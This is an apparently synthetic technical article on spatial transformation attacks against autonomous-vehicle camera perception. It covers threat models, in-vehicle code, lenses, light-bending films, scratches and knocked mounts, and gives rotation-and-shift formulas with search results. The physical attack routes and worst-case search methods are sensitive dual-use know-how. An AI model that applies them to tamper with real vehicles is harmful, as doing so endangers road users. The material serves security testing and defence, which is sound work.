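# Spatial transformation attacks on camera-based perception of autonomous vehicles

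## What a spatial transformation attack is

A spatial transformation attack changes the positions of pixels in an image, rather than their colours, to make a computer vision model give a wrong output. The attacker may rotate the image, shift it sideways or bend parts of it, but it still shows the same scene. In a self-driving vehicle, the images come from cameras, and the wrong output can be a misread sign, a misplaced lane or a planned path that leaves the road.

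Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022), in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, attacked a simulated car that drives on camera frames 384 pixels wide and 160 pixels high. If a front-camera frame of that size is shifted ten pixels to the right, a person still sees the same road, kerb and parked cars, but the colours at many pixel positions change. Of the frame's 61,440 positions, 1,600 in a strip down the left edge lose their content (software often fills the strip with black, which leaves a visible trace). Every other position takes the colour that was ten pixels to its left. The old and new colours may match in a clear sky, but they mostly differ on asphalt, foliage, buildings and lane markings.

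### Adversarial examples and the usual limit on change

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. For image classifiers, which assign one label to a picture, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) requires that the altered image receive a different label from the original and that the two images look similar. Feeding such inputs to a trained model is an evasion attack. Attackers can also tamper with the training data (poisoning) or copy a proprietary model by observing its behaviour (extraction), but neither involves moving pixels in the camera images of a car that is already driving.

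In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's internals, including its gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. This restriction hinders spatial attackers less than most others, because a rotation and shift of the whole frame has only three settings, an angle and two offsets, so an attacker can try many of them. Attacks also differ in aim. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) calls an attack untargeted if any wrong output will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

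The requirement that the two images look similar is hard to make exact, because nobody has a formula for human perception. Most research has put a limit on pixel values in its place. Write each image as a long list of numbers, subtract one list from the other, and measure the size of the difference with a p-norm:

‖x − x′‖ₚ = (Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered image and ε is the largest difference the attacker may make. With p = 1, the norm adds up all the changes; with p = 2, it is ordinary straight-line distance; as p goes to infinity, only the largest change counts. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) also lists L0, which counts how many values changed. Engstrom and colleagues point out that two images that are close in a p-norm look alike, but two images can also look alike when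 their p-norm distance is large.

Moving part of an image can change pixel values substantially. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, with asphalt at 0.3 and lane paint at 0.9. If a painted line moves sideways by more than its own width, every position it has left or entered changes by 0.6. Studies of pixel noise often cap the largest change at 8 brightness steps out of 255, or about 0.03, so the change from moving the line is roughly nineteen times the cap. The movement can also be small. A rotation of one degree about the centre of the 384 by 160 frame shifts the corners by 3.6 pixels and about five sixths of the frame by more than one pixel, and Xiao and colleagues note that even a one-pixel shift can produce a large L2 distance.

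The p-norm also doesn't reliably show which of two movements is larger. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) illustrates this with a shape on a black background. Moving the shape just far enough that it no longer overlaps its old position produces the same L2 distance from the original image as moving it much farther and rotating it. Raising ε enough to admit small rotations would therefore also admit many other images, including some that no longer look like the original.

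The standard defence against pixel noise is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on images altered within the chosen limit. A slightly rotated frame lies far outside that limit, so there is no particular reason to expect this training to protect against it. Engstrom and colleagues found that training classifiers against pixel noise brought no real gain in robustness to rotations and shifts. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to how images form. An object's lighting and material set the brightness of each point, and geometry sets where each point lands in the image. Pixel noise imitates a change in lighting and material, whereas a spatial transformation changes the geometry.

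### From camera image to driving decision

The driving agent is the software that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers build it in two main ways, and *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) includes an example of each.

Their modular agent has separate stages for perception, planning and control. A perception network labels every pixel as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or other static object, and the agent uses these labels to estimate its lane and locate any obstacles. A separate classifier detects whether the car is near an intersection. A planner with hand-written rules then picks one of five states (following the road, turning left, turning right, crossing an intersection, stopping for a hazard) and sets waypoints, which are points ahead that the car should pass through. Finally, a controller compares the waypoints with the car's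 position and speed to set the steering, throttle and brake. Moved pixels directly affect only the perception stage, so they can change how the car drives only by changing what that stage passes to the later ones.

An end-to-end model replaces most of this chain with one network. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes this as treating the entire pipeline as a single learning task. The agent that Piazzesi and colleagues attacked is of this type. Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained it in two stages in *Learning by Cheating* (2019). First, one agent learned to drive with access to the true layout of the street and the position of every other road user. It then taught a second agent, which has no such access and drives by camera. At each step, the second agent takes in the camera frame, the current speed and one of four commands ("follow lane", "turn left", "turn right", "go straight").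 Its network predicts waypoints as positions in the camera image. The agent projects these into the vehicle's coordinates, and a low-level controller converts the resulting path into steering, throttle and brake.

So even here some conventional software operates between the network and the wheels. The term "end-to-end" has also broadened since. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026) applies it to systems with maps, object lists and other internal structure, provided that the learning serves the final driving task, and reports that a planned trajectory has become the dominant output. Engineers can check a trajectory against collisions and the drivable area before the car follows it, but when they test an attack, the choice of controller can hide weaknesses in the network. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li et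 al., 2025) starts from the same concern, that many studies have fooled the models used in driving but it remained unclear whether fooling the model produces a harmful driving action.

### Invariance and equivariance

A model f is invariant to a transformation T if f(T(x)) = f(x), meaning that transforming the image x does not change the output. Classifiers should be invariant, because a stop sign is still a stop sign when it appears ten pixels further to the right. A model is equivariant to T if f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)), where T′ is the matching change in the output. If a lane moves ten pixels to the right in the image, its outline in a lane map should move by the same amount. Many driving components need both properties. An object detector should still label a pedestrian as a pedestrian, and the box it draws should move with the person.

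Research on image classifiers measures failures of invariance, which are easy to identify because the label either changes or does not. Waypoints and steering angles, however, change at least slightly under almost any transformation, and they often should. A tester therefore cannot count every change as a successful attack and needs another criterion to distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones.

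The correct output depends on why the image shifted. If the car turns slightly to the left, the road appears further to the right in the camera image, and the planned path should follow it. If an attacker shifts the image by the same amount while the car has not turned, the correct path on the ground stays the same, but the frame looks much the same as in the first case, apart from perspective effects and the strip at the edge. An equivariant network, which good lane following requires, will put its waypoints on the shifted lane in both cases. With a camera that covers 90 degrees horizontally, ten pixels near the middle of a 384-pixel-wide frame correspond to about 3 degrees of heading, or roughly a metre sideways at twenty metres.

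For this reason, results on image classifiers do not carry over directly to driving. A classifier that changes its label after a small shift has a defect, which more varied training data may well reduce, but a driving network may plan a wrong path after the same shift because it tracks lanes properly. The error may also be too small to matter, or the car may correct it a moment later, and accuracy on still pictures measures neither. The classifier results apply most directly to the parts of an agent that classify, such as the intersection detector in the modular agent of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, where a wrong answer could put the planner in the wrong state.

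### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model runs on recorded images, and the tester compares its outputs with what a human driver did or with its outputs for the same images before the attack. The model's errors have no effect on the next image because the recording is fixed. Such tests are easy to run and repeat. Guan and colleagues object that they cannot measure how well a model recovers from its own mistakes, and that a recorded drive is only one of several acceptable ways to handle a situation. They add that a model can score well by relying on the car's own motion and making little use of the camera images. Such a model will look robust to any attack on those images.

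In a closed-loop test, the model's outputs drive the car, and the next image shows the scene from the car's new position. Small errors can then add up. A car that drifts from its lane may reach positions that were rare in its training data, where the model does even worse. The car may also steer back before anything happens. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) associates closed-loop evaluation with simulation. Closed-loop tests on real roads exist, but few people would run a deliberate attack in one. Simulation takes a lot of computing power, and its rendered images differ from real ones. Traffic and other random elements can also make two drives with the same settings turn out differently, so testers need baseline runs without any attack to see how often the agent fails by itself.

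CARLA, an open-source simulator introduced by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, is widely used for this work. The original version had two towns, with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of drivable road, other cars and pedestrians that move on their own, and 18 combinations of light and weather. The user sets the position and field of view of each camera. The simulator runs as a server that renders the scene and sends sensor readings to a client program, which sends back steering, throttle and brake commands. An attack on the images needs only a few lines of code to alter each frame before the driving agent uses it. CARLA also supplies the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, and records collisions and how far the car strays onto sidewalks or into oncoming lanes. This data comes from the simulated street rather than the camera images, so it stays correct however much an attacker shifts the images.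 CARLA's current documentation covers version 1.0, which adds highways and rural roads and can connect complete driving systems such as Autoware in closed loop.

### Origin of the attack

This line of work began as an attempt to measure invariance. Fawzi and Frossard scored a classifier on each image by the smallest transformation that changed its label. Since L2 distance misjudges movement, they measured a transformation by the shortest path from the original image to the transformed one, adding up the changes over many tiny steps. By this measure, convolutional networks, the usual type of image network at the time, were not invariant even to slight combinations of shifting, rotating and scaling natural images. They also found that two classifiers with similar accuracy could have quite different scores, so accuracy alone would not have exposed the weakness.

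Engstrom and colleagues credit that paper as the first, to their knowledge, to observe that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks. In *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) turned the path-based idea into an attack, ManiFool, which uses gradients to move step by step towards a transformation that changes the label. Engstrom and colleagues dropped the path measure and set plain ranges for the rotation angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts. They called the set of permitted transformations the attack space, and found that a few random tries within it were often enough to fool a network. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues instead used a flow field, a table that gives each pixel its own small displacement. Huang and colleagues class both methods as attacks by "natural transformations", while other authors discuss the same subject as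 geometric or spatial robustness.

Research on these attacks in driving simulators grew out of fault testing. *AVFI* (2019) presented a tool that intercepts camera frames from the CARLA simulator, alters them to imitate sensor faults, passes them to a driving network, and counts the resulting traffic violations per kilometre. The tool did not search for the most harmful alteration, as an attacker would. Piazzesi and colleagues introduced such a search in 2022, when they ran the rotation-and-shift attack from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library, against the *Learning by Cheating* agent on every frame of its drives. The results were close to those of the baseline runs. Wong and colleagues have since tested attacks on three open-source CARLA agents, but they used adversarial patches, which are patterns placed in the scene, rather than spatial transformations.

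## Who could alter the picture, and by what route

A threat model specifies what an attacker can reach, what they know and what they may change. A test result means little without one. A simulated car may leave the road only because the attack relied on powers that no real attacker has, or stay on it only because the tester allowed the attacker too little.

### Writing the threat model

For a spatial transformation attack, the threat model comes down to six choices:

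- The point of access. The attacker may put something on or in front of the lens, move the camera, disturb its electronics from outside, or run code somewhere between the camera and the driving network.
- Knowledge of the model. The attacker may have white-box or black-box access, or may never touch the model and work only from general knowledge of cameras.
- The attack space, with numbers, such as rotations up to 30 degrees.
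- The goal. Any error may count, or only a chosen manoeuvre, such as drifting into the oncoming lane or braking late.
- The duration. The attacker may alter one frame, choose a new transformation for every frame, or apply one fixed transformation for the whole drive.
- The chance of discovery. A person may see the device, or a monitor may flag the frames.

An attacker's point of access limits most of their other choices. Someone who attaches a lens to a parked car and leaves can apply only one transformation for the whole drive. An attacker whose code intercepts the frames can transform each one differently, but may still be unable to search for the most harmful transformation. Finding the most harmful rotation of a frame, for example, requires the network's output for many rotated copies before the car acts on the original. Code on the driving computer might obtain those outputs. Code inside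 a camera probably can't, because the camera is built to send images out, so the attacker would have to work out the transformations beforehand on a similar model.

Published threat models differ considerably in how much the attacker knows. *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's software and never sees its camera images, but can get close to the parked car. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows roughly how the camera is configured and which family of models it feeds, and can query a stand-in model while designing the attack. After installation, that attacker has no further contact with the car.

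Researchers studying attacks on classifiers consider whether the altered image looks like the original to a person, but nobody watches most of the frames that a driving network receives. Zhou and colleagues point out that the driver usually can't see them at all. A large shift that would be obvious on a screen may therefore go unnoticed, while a small device on the windscreen would reveal the attack. The threat model should separate whether a person would notice anything on the vehicle from whether software would detect anything in the frames.

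It also helps to state what the attacker cannot do, so that readers can see which other results are comparable. Emamy and colleagues do this in their benchmark for hostile driving by other cars, listed in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle security conference. Their attacker has black-box access and acts only through physically valid driving. They rule out sensor spoofing, tampering with communications or code, and access to the model's internals.

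Carmakers have their own format for this work, the Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment in ISO/SAE 21434. In the same programme, Woo and Lee of the Korea Testing & Research Institute argue that software-centred threat modelling misses weaknesses in AI models and in the physical layer. They extended the method with a library of known attacks and used it to assess an automated driving system. They identified 29% more AI-specific risks than with STRIDE alone, a common checklist of software threats. A tester who wants a manufacturer to act on a finding would do well to present it in the ISO/SAE 21434 format.

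The rotation-and-shift experiment of Piazzesi and colleagues shows why these choices matter. Their frame-by-frame search represents an attacker inside the vehicle's software who has time to run it. By contrast, someone with a lens or a strip of film can apply only one transformation, though possibly a much larger one.

### Altering frames inside the vehicle

In the digital route, malicious code changes the frames after the camera captures them and before the driving network receives them. The code could run in the camera's firmware or on the driving computer. It can apply any transformation, such as the same ten-pixel shift for a month, a new rotation for each frame, or a flow field that bends a single lane line. It can also disguise the empty strip that a shift leaves at the edge of the frame.

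An attacker could alter the picture through the supply chain. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Pajic, 2023) reports that Tier 1 manufacturers, which supply parts directly to carmakers, have already exposed vulnerabilities to Trojans that could stealthily alter sensor outputs. A Trojan is malicious code hidden inside a component that otherwise works normally. The paper studies such attacks under practical limits: the attacker has only partial information and must respect the data structures that protect the integrity of the sensor's output. Partial information would hamper an attacker who wants the camera to agree with other sensors about a false object. It matters much less for a fixed shift, since the code can move every pixel ten places to the right without information about what the picture shows. But the shifted picture would still disagree with the other sensors, and a system that compares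 them could detect this.

Cables connect the cameras to the driving computer, so an attacker needs deep control of the vehicle to alter frames on the way. Someone with that much control could more easily do worse things, such as commanding the brakes or steering directly. Research on optical attacks largely avoids this problem. The attacker in He and colleagues, for instance, does not compromise the camera's electronics, its firmware, the driving software or the data path.

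The usual reply is that people have already gained deep control of cars, sometimes remotely. Stefan Savage of the University of California, San Diego, notes in a keynote abstract in the USENIX programme that researchers have demonstrated several remote takeovers of passenger vehicles over the past fifteen years, including control of the drivetrain, brakes and steering. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2026) describes further weaknesses in the mobile link of Tesla's Model 3 and Cybertruck, including that a false base station can hijack the connection and that text messages can reach the car without the driver's knowledge. An intruder who exploited these weaknesses would still have to get from the mobile connection to the camera frames.

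The reply shows that an outsider can reach the inside of a car, but it doesn't answer the objection that a capable attacker would control the brakes and steering instead of altering images. The researchers did that in the takeovers Savage cites. Two kinds of attacker would still have a reason to move pixels. One has a Trojan confined to a camera module, which can alter images but may be unable to send steering commands. The other wants a crash to pass for an accident and may prefer one that looks like an ordinary perception error, since investigators would find that the driving agent itself had issued the steering command.

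Neither kind has a record of real attacks. Savage finds little evidence that remote takeovers happen outside research. In another keynote abstract, André Weimerskirch of the security company Block Harbor says that confirmed incidents remain largely limited to vehicle theft and chip tuning, although he expects AI to lower the skill and money that an attack requires. So the digital route is technically credible but probably rare. Testers also have reason to use it for convenience, because software can reproduce, at least approximately, the displacement that a film or a bent bracket would cause.

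### Lenses in front of the camera

An optical attacker changes the light before the camera records it, so the driving software receives a genuine image from an uncompromised camera, and data integrity checks would pass.

Zhou and colleagues call their version LensAttack. It targets monocular depth estimation, in which a network judges the distance of everything in view from a single image. The basis is simple geometry. An object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car twice as far away looks half as large. A concave lens in front of the camera makes the car look smaller, and therefore farther away, while a convex lens in a suitable position makes it look larger and nearer. If m₀ is the magnification without the attack lens and m₁ the magnification with it, the apparent depth should be

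apparent depth = true depth × |m₀ / m₁|

The lens scales the picture about a centre, moving each point in proportion to its distance from that centre. This is a spatial transformation but not a rigid one, because a rigid transformation can only rotate and shift the picture. If the lens covers only part of the view, it scales a disc within the frame and produces a sharp break at the disc's edge.

The paper first imitates the effect in software, without blur, on street images from the KITTI driving dataset. Three depth networks, Monodepth2, Depth Hints and Lite-Mono, all changed their estimates. For Monodepth2, the paper gives the target car's depth in metres, which can be set against the depth that the change in size alone would imply:

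| Change to the image | Depth before (m) | Depth implied by size (m) | Depth reported (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame cropped to 0.8 | 21.08 | 16.9 | 16.44 |
| Whole frame cropped to 0.6 | 21.08 | 12.6 | 14.00 |
| Area around the car enlarged 2 times | 24.66 | 12.3 | 17.29 |
| Area around the car enlarged 3 times | 24.66 | 8.2 | 11.37 |
| Area around the car shrunk to 0.8 | 13.97 | 17.5 | 14.30 |
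| Area around the car shrunk to 0.6 | 13.97 | 23.3 | 14.78 |

The network's depth estimates followed the geometry fairly closely when the whole frame changed, less closely when only the area around the car grew, and hardly at all when that area shrank. One likely reason, which Zhou and colleagues mention, is that depth networks seem to rely on learned cues such as colour, location and shadows as well as size. A shrunken car surrounded by unchanged road keeps many of those cues. This weakens the attack where it would be most dangerous, because a car that overestimates the distance to the vehicle ahead can follow too closely or brake late.

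The physical tests used roof-mounted cameras on a Chevrolet Bolt and, separately, a phone camera, with a target car 6, 9 or 12 metres away. With one concave lens and the target at 6 metres, the formula predicted a reading of 7.61 metres. Monodepth2 gave 7.73 metres from the Bolt's camera, close to the prediction, but 6.00 metres from the phone, below the phone's 6.89 metres without a lens. With the strongest concave setting and the target at 12 metres, the predicted reading was 17.60 metres. The phone's reading rose from 12.67 to 16.73 metres, but the Bolt's rose only from 11.67 to 12.26.

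The paper reports average error rates of 11.48% for concave lenses and 29.84% for convex ones. These rates measure how far the estimated depth fell from the depth the attacker intended, not from the car's true distance, so a low rate indicates a well-controlled attack. A rate can also be low because the attacker intended little change in depth. In several concave settings, the intended depth was within a few percent of the true one, and Monodepth2 was already off by 2.78% to 14.89% with no lens in place. The convex average excludes the settings at which the object detector failed to detect the car. On the Bolt at 6 metres, this removed four of the nine settings, with errors from 75% to almost 800%.

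Blur accounts for much of the gap between simulation and practice. The attack lens changes the focus of the part of the view it covers, and the fixed-focus cameras usually used in cars cannot adjust. Zhou and colleagues accept that a blur detector could expose the attack, that other sensors such as radar could supply the correct distance, and that a person could notice their prototype. They measured the attack's effect only on the depth estimate, so their results don't show how often it would make a complete driving system brake late.

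### A film that turns the view

*Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, which won a best paper award at USENIX, describes the optical attack closest to a rigid shift. Calipari and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich placed a film in front of a sensor to bend light by a fixed angle, so the sensor received light from a slightly different direction than its software assumed. They tested the attack in simulation, in the laboratory and on an autonomous research vehicle.

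A shift of 20 degrees significantly affected lane detection from camera images. It also affected LiDAR odometry, which estimates a vehicle's own movement from successive laser scans. Object detectors' confidence scores fell only slightly, but the detected objects were in the wrong places. According to the paper, such a shift could cause a vehicle to enter the opposite lane unintentionally.

One would expect this pattern from equivariant perception, in which boxes and lanes move with the image. The object and lane detectors have not malfunctioned, but the vehicle's software assumes that the camera points straight ahead when it converts image positions into road positions, and that assumption is now false.

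For the camera described earlier, which covers 90 degrees across 384 pixels, a displacement of 20 degrees moves the middle of the picture by about 70 pixels, or 18% of the frame's width. A point on the road 20 metres ahead appears about 7 metres, or roughly two lanes, to one side. Points towards one edge of the frame move farther than points in the middle, so a uniform shift in software only approximates the effect.

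A software shift also leaves an empty strip at the edge of the frame, while the film does not, because a camera with a turned view records real scenery all the way across. A driving network might react to the black strip itself, which would make the software shift look more harmful than the film. A monitor that checks for such strips would detect the software shift but not the film. Testers who want to imitate the film should therefore render the scene from a turned camera in the simulator, or capture a wider image and crop it.

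### Scratches that imitate a change of geometry

A scratch on a camera lens can affect depth estimates much like an attack that moves pixels, although the scratch leaves them in place. He et al. studied small scratches on the lens or its protective cover. When a bright, compact light such as a headlight shines through the damaged area, the scratch scatters some of the light into a streak across the image. The streak covers or distorts outlines and contrasts near a vehicle, and the depth network misjudges the vehicle's distance.

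They first rendered streaks in software on 892 frames from the nuScenes driving dataset and searched for scratches that would shift a target vehicle's estimated distance in a chosen direction. The same scratches had to work for a whole sequence of frames. At night, they made the network md4all underestimate vehicles' distance by about 32% and DCPI-Depth overestimate it by about 36%. Random scratches had a smaller effect in every condition, at most about 8%. This comparison separates the effect of an attack from that of ordinary wear. Tests of rotations likewise need to compare rotations found by search, which an attacker might use, with random ones, which an accident might cause.

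Networks that detect objects in 3D were more resistant, with changes of at most 8.5%, but by day they still lost about 6% to 8% of the vehicles they had found in the clean images.

A real attacker has to make the scratch before meeting the traffic it is meant to affect. On scenes and vehicles that the search had not used, but with the target at a similar distance and angle, the scratches kept 24% to 92% of their effect, depending on the network, the direction and the time of day. Any fixed attack on the camera, including a fixed rotation, faces this difficulty because one setting has to work on many different views.

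In physical tests, He and colleagues placed two cameras together, one with a scratched cover and one with a clean one, while a car drove towards them. The scratches had the most effect at around 20 metres. In the strongest case, the car's estimated distance was 20 metres through the clean cover and about 26 metres through the scratched one. With the car's lights off at night, the scratched cover changed the average estimate by only 0.1% for md4all and 1.6% for OVM3D, a three-dimensional detector, which is good evidence that the streak caused the error and not the cover itself. In a separate trial, they scratched one side of a stereo camera, which measures depth by comparing two views. The camera then measured a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away.

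A tester cannot tell from a wrong distance estimate alone whether pixels moved, because a lens and a scratch can both make a car seem farther away. Training a network on scaled images would prepare it for the lens but probably do little about the scratch.

### Knocked mounts

A knock in a car park, a careless windscreen replacement or a deliberate twist can also change the direction a camera points. All three have the same effect on the image, so in these cases only intent distinguishes an attack from a fault.

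The direction of the camera's movement determines the transformation. If the camera rolls about its viewing axis, the picture rotates exactly as in a rigid transformation. If it turns to the side, the picture shifts almost uniformly, by a little over 3 pixels per degree near the middle of the example frame. If it tips up or down, the picture shifts vertically. If it moves sideways without turning, near objects shift more than distant ones, which no rigid transformation can reproduce, but this effect is small at driving distances. A 2-centimetre move shifts an object 20 metres away by about a fifth of a pixel.

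Even a small tilt can matter for software that infers distance from a point's vertical position in the image. Suppose a camera sits 1.5 metres above a flat road. A point on the road 20 metres ahead lies about 4.3 degrees below the horizontal. If the camera tips down by one degree and the software still assumes it is level, the software calculates that the point is only 3.3 degrees below the horizontal and places it 26 metres ahead.

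The closest experimental evidence on knocked cameras comes from the film used by Calipari and colleagues, which also changes the direction of view, but by 20 degrees, far more than a typical knock would. A knocked camera stays misaligned until someone recalibrates it or a monitor for displaced cameras raises an alarm.

### Sound and electromagnetic interference

Some cameras contain a stabiliser that compensates for shake, and sound can disturb it. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments in which ultrasound disturbed the stabiliser of a car's camera, blurring its images and severely degrading object detection.

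Whether this counts as a spatial transformation depends on timing. If the stabiliser moves while the camera is exposing a frame, each point smears across several pixels and the image blurs. If it stays displaced for the whole exposure, the entire frame shifts, which is a spatial transformation. The mechanism could in principle produce small shifts, no larger than the stabiliser's range of travel, but the reported harm comes from blur, which a test that only shifts frames would miss.

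Electromagnetic interference can instead produce coloured strips in the image. A camera sends its image to the next stage row by row, each row as a packet of data. Signals injected into the camera's circuits can make packets go missing, and the system then misreads the colours of some rows when it reassembles the image. Liao and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration that used a compact device close to the camera of a car in operation.

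Real attack images are expensive to collect, so they wrote a simulation of the strips. In the affected rows, it swaps red and blue values with green values taken from the next row. Strictly speaking, some values do move, but only by one row, and the visible damage is to colour. They compared the simulation with 300 real attack images and found no significant difference in how much the two degraded a range of object detectors. (A test that finds no difference does not prove that the two are the same, but the trends also matched across models.)

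They then applied simulated strips to traffic images from the BDD100K dataset and tested three networks that detect objects and mark the drivable area. For one of them, YOLOP, the detection score in clear weather fell from 0.755 with no attack to 0.648 with up to 6 strips, 0.438 with 7 to 12, and 0.255 with 13 to 20. The score for the drivable area fell much less, from 0.913 to 0.807. Motorway scenes were affected the most, with detection scores between 0.208 and 0.240 in the most severe condition.

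The strips hid objects but left most of the road where it was, whereas the light-bending film put objects and lanes in the wrong place and barely lowered the object detectors' confidence. The two studies used different networks and measures, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the mechanisms. It also means that a tester cannot substitute one kind of attack for the other. Driving scores for simulated acoustic and electromagnetic attacks appear later, with the other CARLA experiments.

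### Matching the route to the transformation

The table gives the transformations that each route can produce, and so the attack space that a test of that route should use.

| Route | Effect on the picture | Spatial transformations it can produce | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the camera or driving computer | Moves pixels as the attacker chooses | Any, including rotation, shift, scaling and flow fields | One frame, every frame, or fixed for the drive |
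| Lens in front of the camera | Moves pixels and often blurs them | Scaling of the whole frame or of a disc within it | Usually fixed while the lens is attached |
| Light-bending film | Moves pixels | A nearly uniform shift, as if the camera had turned; tested at 20 degrees | Fixed while the film is attached |
| Knocked or misaligned mount | Moves pixels | Rotation if the camera rolls; a nearly uniform shift if it turns or tips | Fixed until recalibration |
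| Sound that disturbs the stabiliser | Mainly blurs | Small shifts in principle; the reported harm is from blur | While the sound lasts |
| Electromagnetic interference | Corrupts colours in strips | None, apart from one-row displacements within the strips | While the signal lasts |
| Scratched lens or cover | Adds streaks of light | None | Permanent, but visible only with a suitable bright light |

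## Rotating and shifting the whole frame

Engstrom and colleagues worked out the rotation-and-shift attack, with its one angle and two offsets, in detail for image classifiers.

### The formula

Measure positions in pixels from the centre of the image, with u counted to the right and v counted downwards. To rotate the picture by an angle θ and then shift it by δu and δv, the attack moves the pixel at (u, v) to a new position (u′, v′):

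u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Take a pixel 100 to the right of the centre and 40 above it, at (100, −40). Rotate the picture by 5 degrees and shift it 10 pixels to the right. The cosine of 5 degrees is 0.9962 and the sine is 0.0872, so

u′ = 100 × 0.9962 + 40 × 0.0872 + 10 = 113.1

v′ = 100 × 0.0872 − 40 × 0.9962 + 0 = −31.1

This pixel moves about 13 places right and 9 down, while the pixel at the centre moves only the 10 places of the shift.

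The order of the two steps slightly changes the result. If the software shifts before it rotates, the same pixel lands at (113.1, −30.3), almost one pixel lower. Implementations also differ in when they crop. Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.spatial* (2019), part of a public tool for testing models, rotates the picture, crops it to the original frame and then shifts it. The crop removes any content that the rotation pushed over the edge, even if the shift would have brought it back. Two testers who report the same three numbers may therefore have used slightly different images.

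### Interpolation

The new positions are rarely whole numbers, so the software works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it calculates where the content came from in the old one and blends the four old pixels around that point. In bilinear interpolation, each of the four gets the weight

(1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance)

In the example, the new pixel at (113, −31) takes its colour from the point (99.91, −39.86) in the original image. The original pixel at (100, −40) therefore supplies 78% of the colour, (100, −39) 13%, (99, −40) 8% and (99, −39) 1%.

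Blending softens fine detail. If a lane line one pixel wide has a brightness of 0.9 on asphalt of 0.3, a sideways shift of half a pixel turns it into a line two pixels wide with a brightness of 0.6. A model might then fail because of the softening rather than the movement. Shifts by whole pixels need no blending, so they can show the effect of movement alone. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested XCiT-Small, a transformer-based image classifier, on randomly shifted images. Whole-pixel shifts changed the label of 8.6% of images, so movement alone is evidently enough to cause errors. Half-pixel shifts, made with a different kind of interpolation, changed 10.2%.

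### Empty borders

A rotation or shift also leaves part of the frame empty. On the 384 by 160 frame used earlier, a rotation of 5 degrees empties about 6% of the area and a rotation of 30 degrees about 28%. (A square image loses only about 15% at 30 degrees, because it has no long ends to swing out of view.)

Rotating or shifting an image leaves gaps at its edges, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black in their main experiments. Other options are to fill the gaps by reflecting the image at its edges, or to place each image on a larger black canvas before transforming it, so that no content leaves the frame. If the frame is cropped from a wider image, there is no gap to fill.

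Black borders could cause errors in two ways. The transformation pushes part of the image out of the frame, which may include the object the model has to recognise. The border also adds a long, straight, high-contrast edge, which the training images seldom contained and a driving network might mistake for a kerb or lane boundary. If either effect explained the errors, the attack would reveal little about movement itself, so the experiments need a control.

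### Searching for the worst setting

The attacker looks for the three numbers that make the model do worst. Engstrom and colleagues write this as a maximisation:

maximise L(T(x; δu, δv, θ), y) over δu, δv and θ

Here x is the original image, T(x; δu, δv, θ) is the transformed one, y is the correct label and L is the model's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 at a probability of 90% and 2.30 at 10%.

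They tried three ways to find the maximum loss. The gradient method starts from random settings and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Grid search tries every combination from an evenly spaced list. Worst-of-k tries k random transformations and keeps the one on which the model does worst. Only the gradient method needs white-box access.

The attack could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by roughly 10% of its size. The shift limit was 3 pixels for MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 pixels square) and CIFAR10 (colour photographs in ten classes, 32 pixels square). For ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes), it was 24 pixels out of 299, which is closer to 8%. The grid combined 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles spaced 2 degrees apart, giving 775 candidates.

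The table gives the accuracy of normally trained classifiers under each search.

| Search | Access | Work per image | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | None | None | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient steps | White-box | 200 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
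| Worst-of-10 | Black-box | 10 queries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | Black-box | Up to 775 queries | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Grid search reduced accuracy from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the attacker found a harmful setting for about 59% of the images that the classifier had got right. Trying only ten random settings was enough to cause more than half of the ImageNet drop.

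The gradient method performed poorly, even though it needs the most access to the model. On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps were about as effective as a single random transformation.

Rotation was more harmful than shifting within these limits. A grid search over angles alone reduced the ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 45%, while a search over shifts alone reduced it to 60%. The two also reinforce each other. On MNIST, accuracy was 71% under rotations alone, 90% under shifts alone, and 26% under both.

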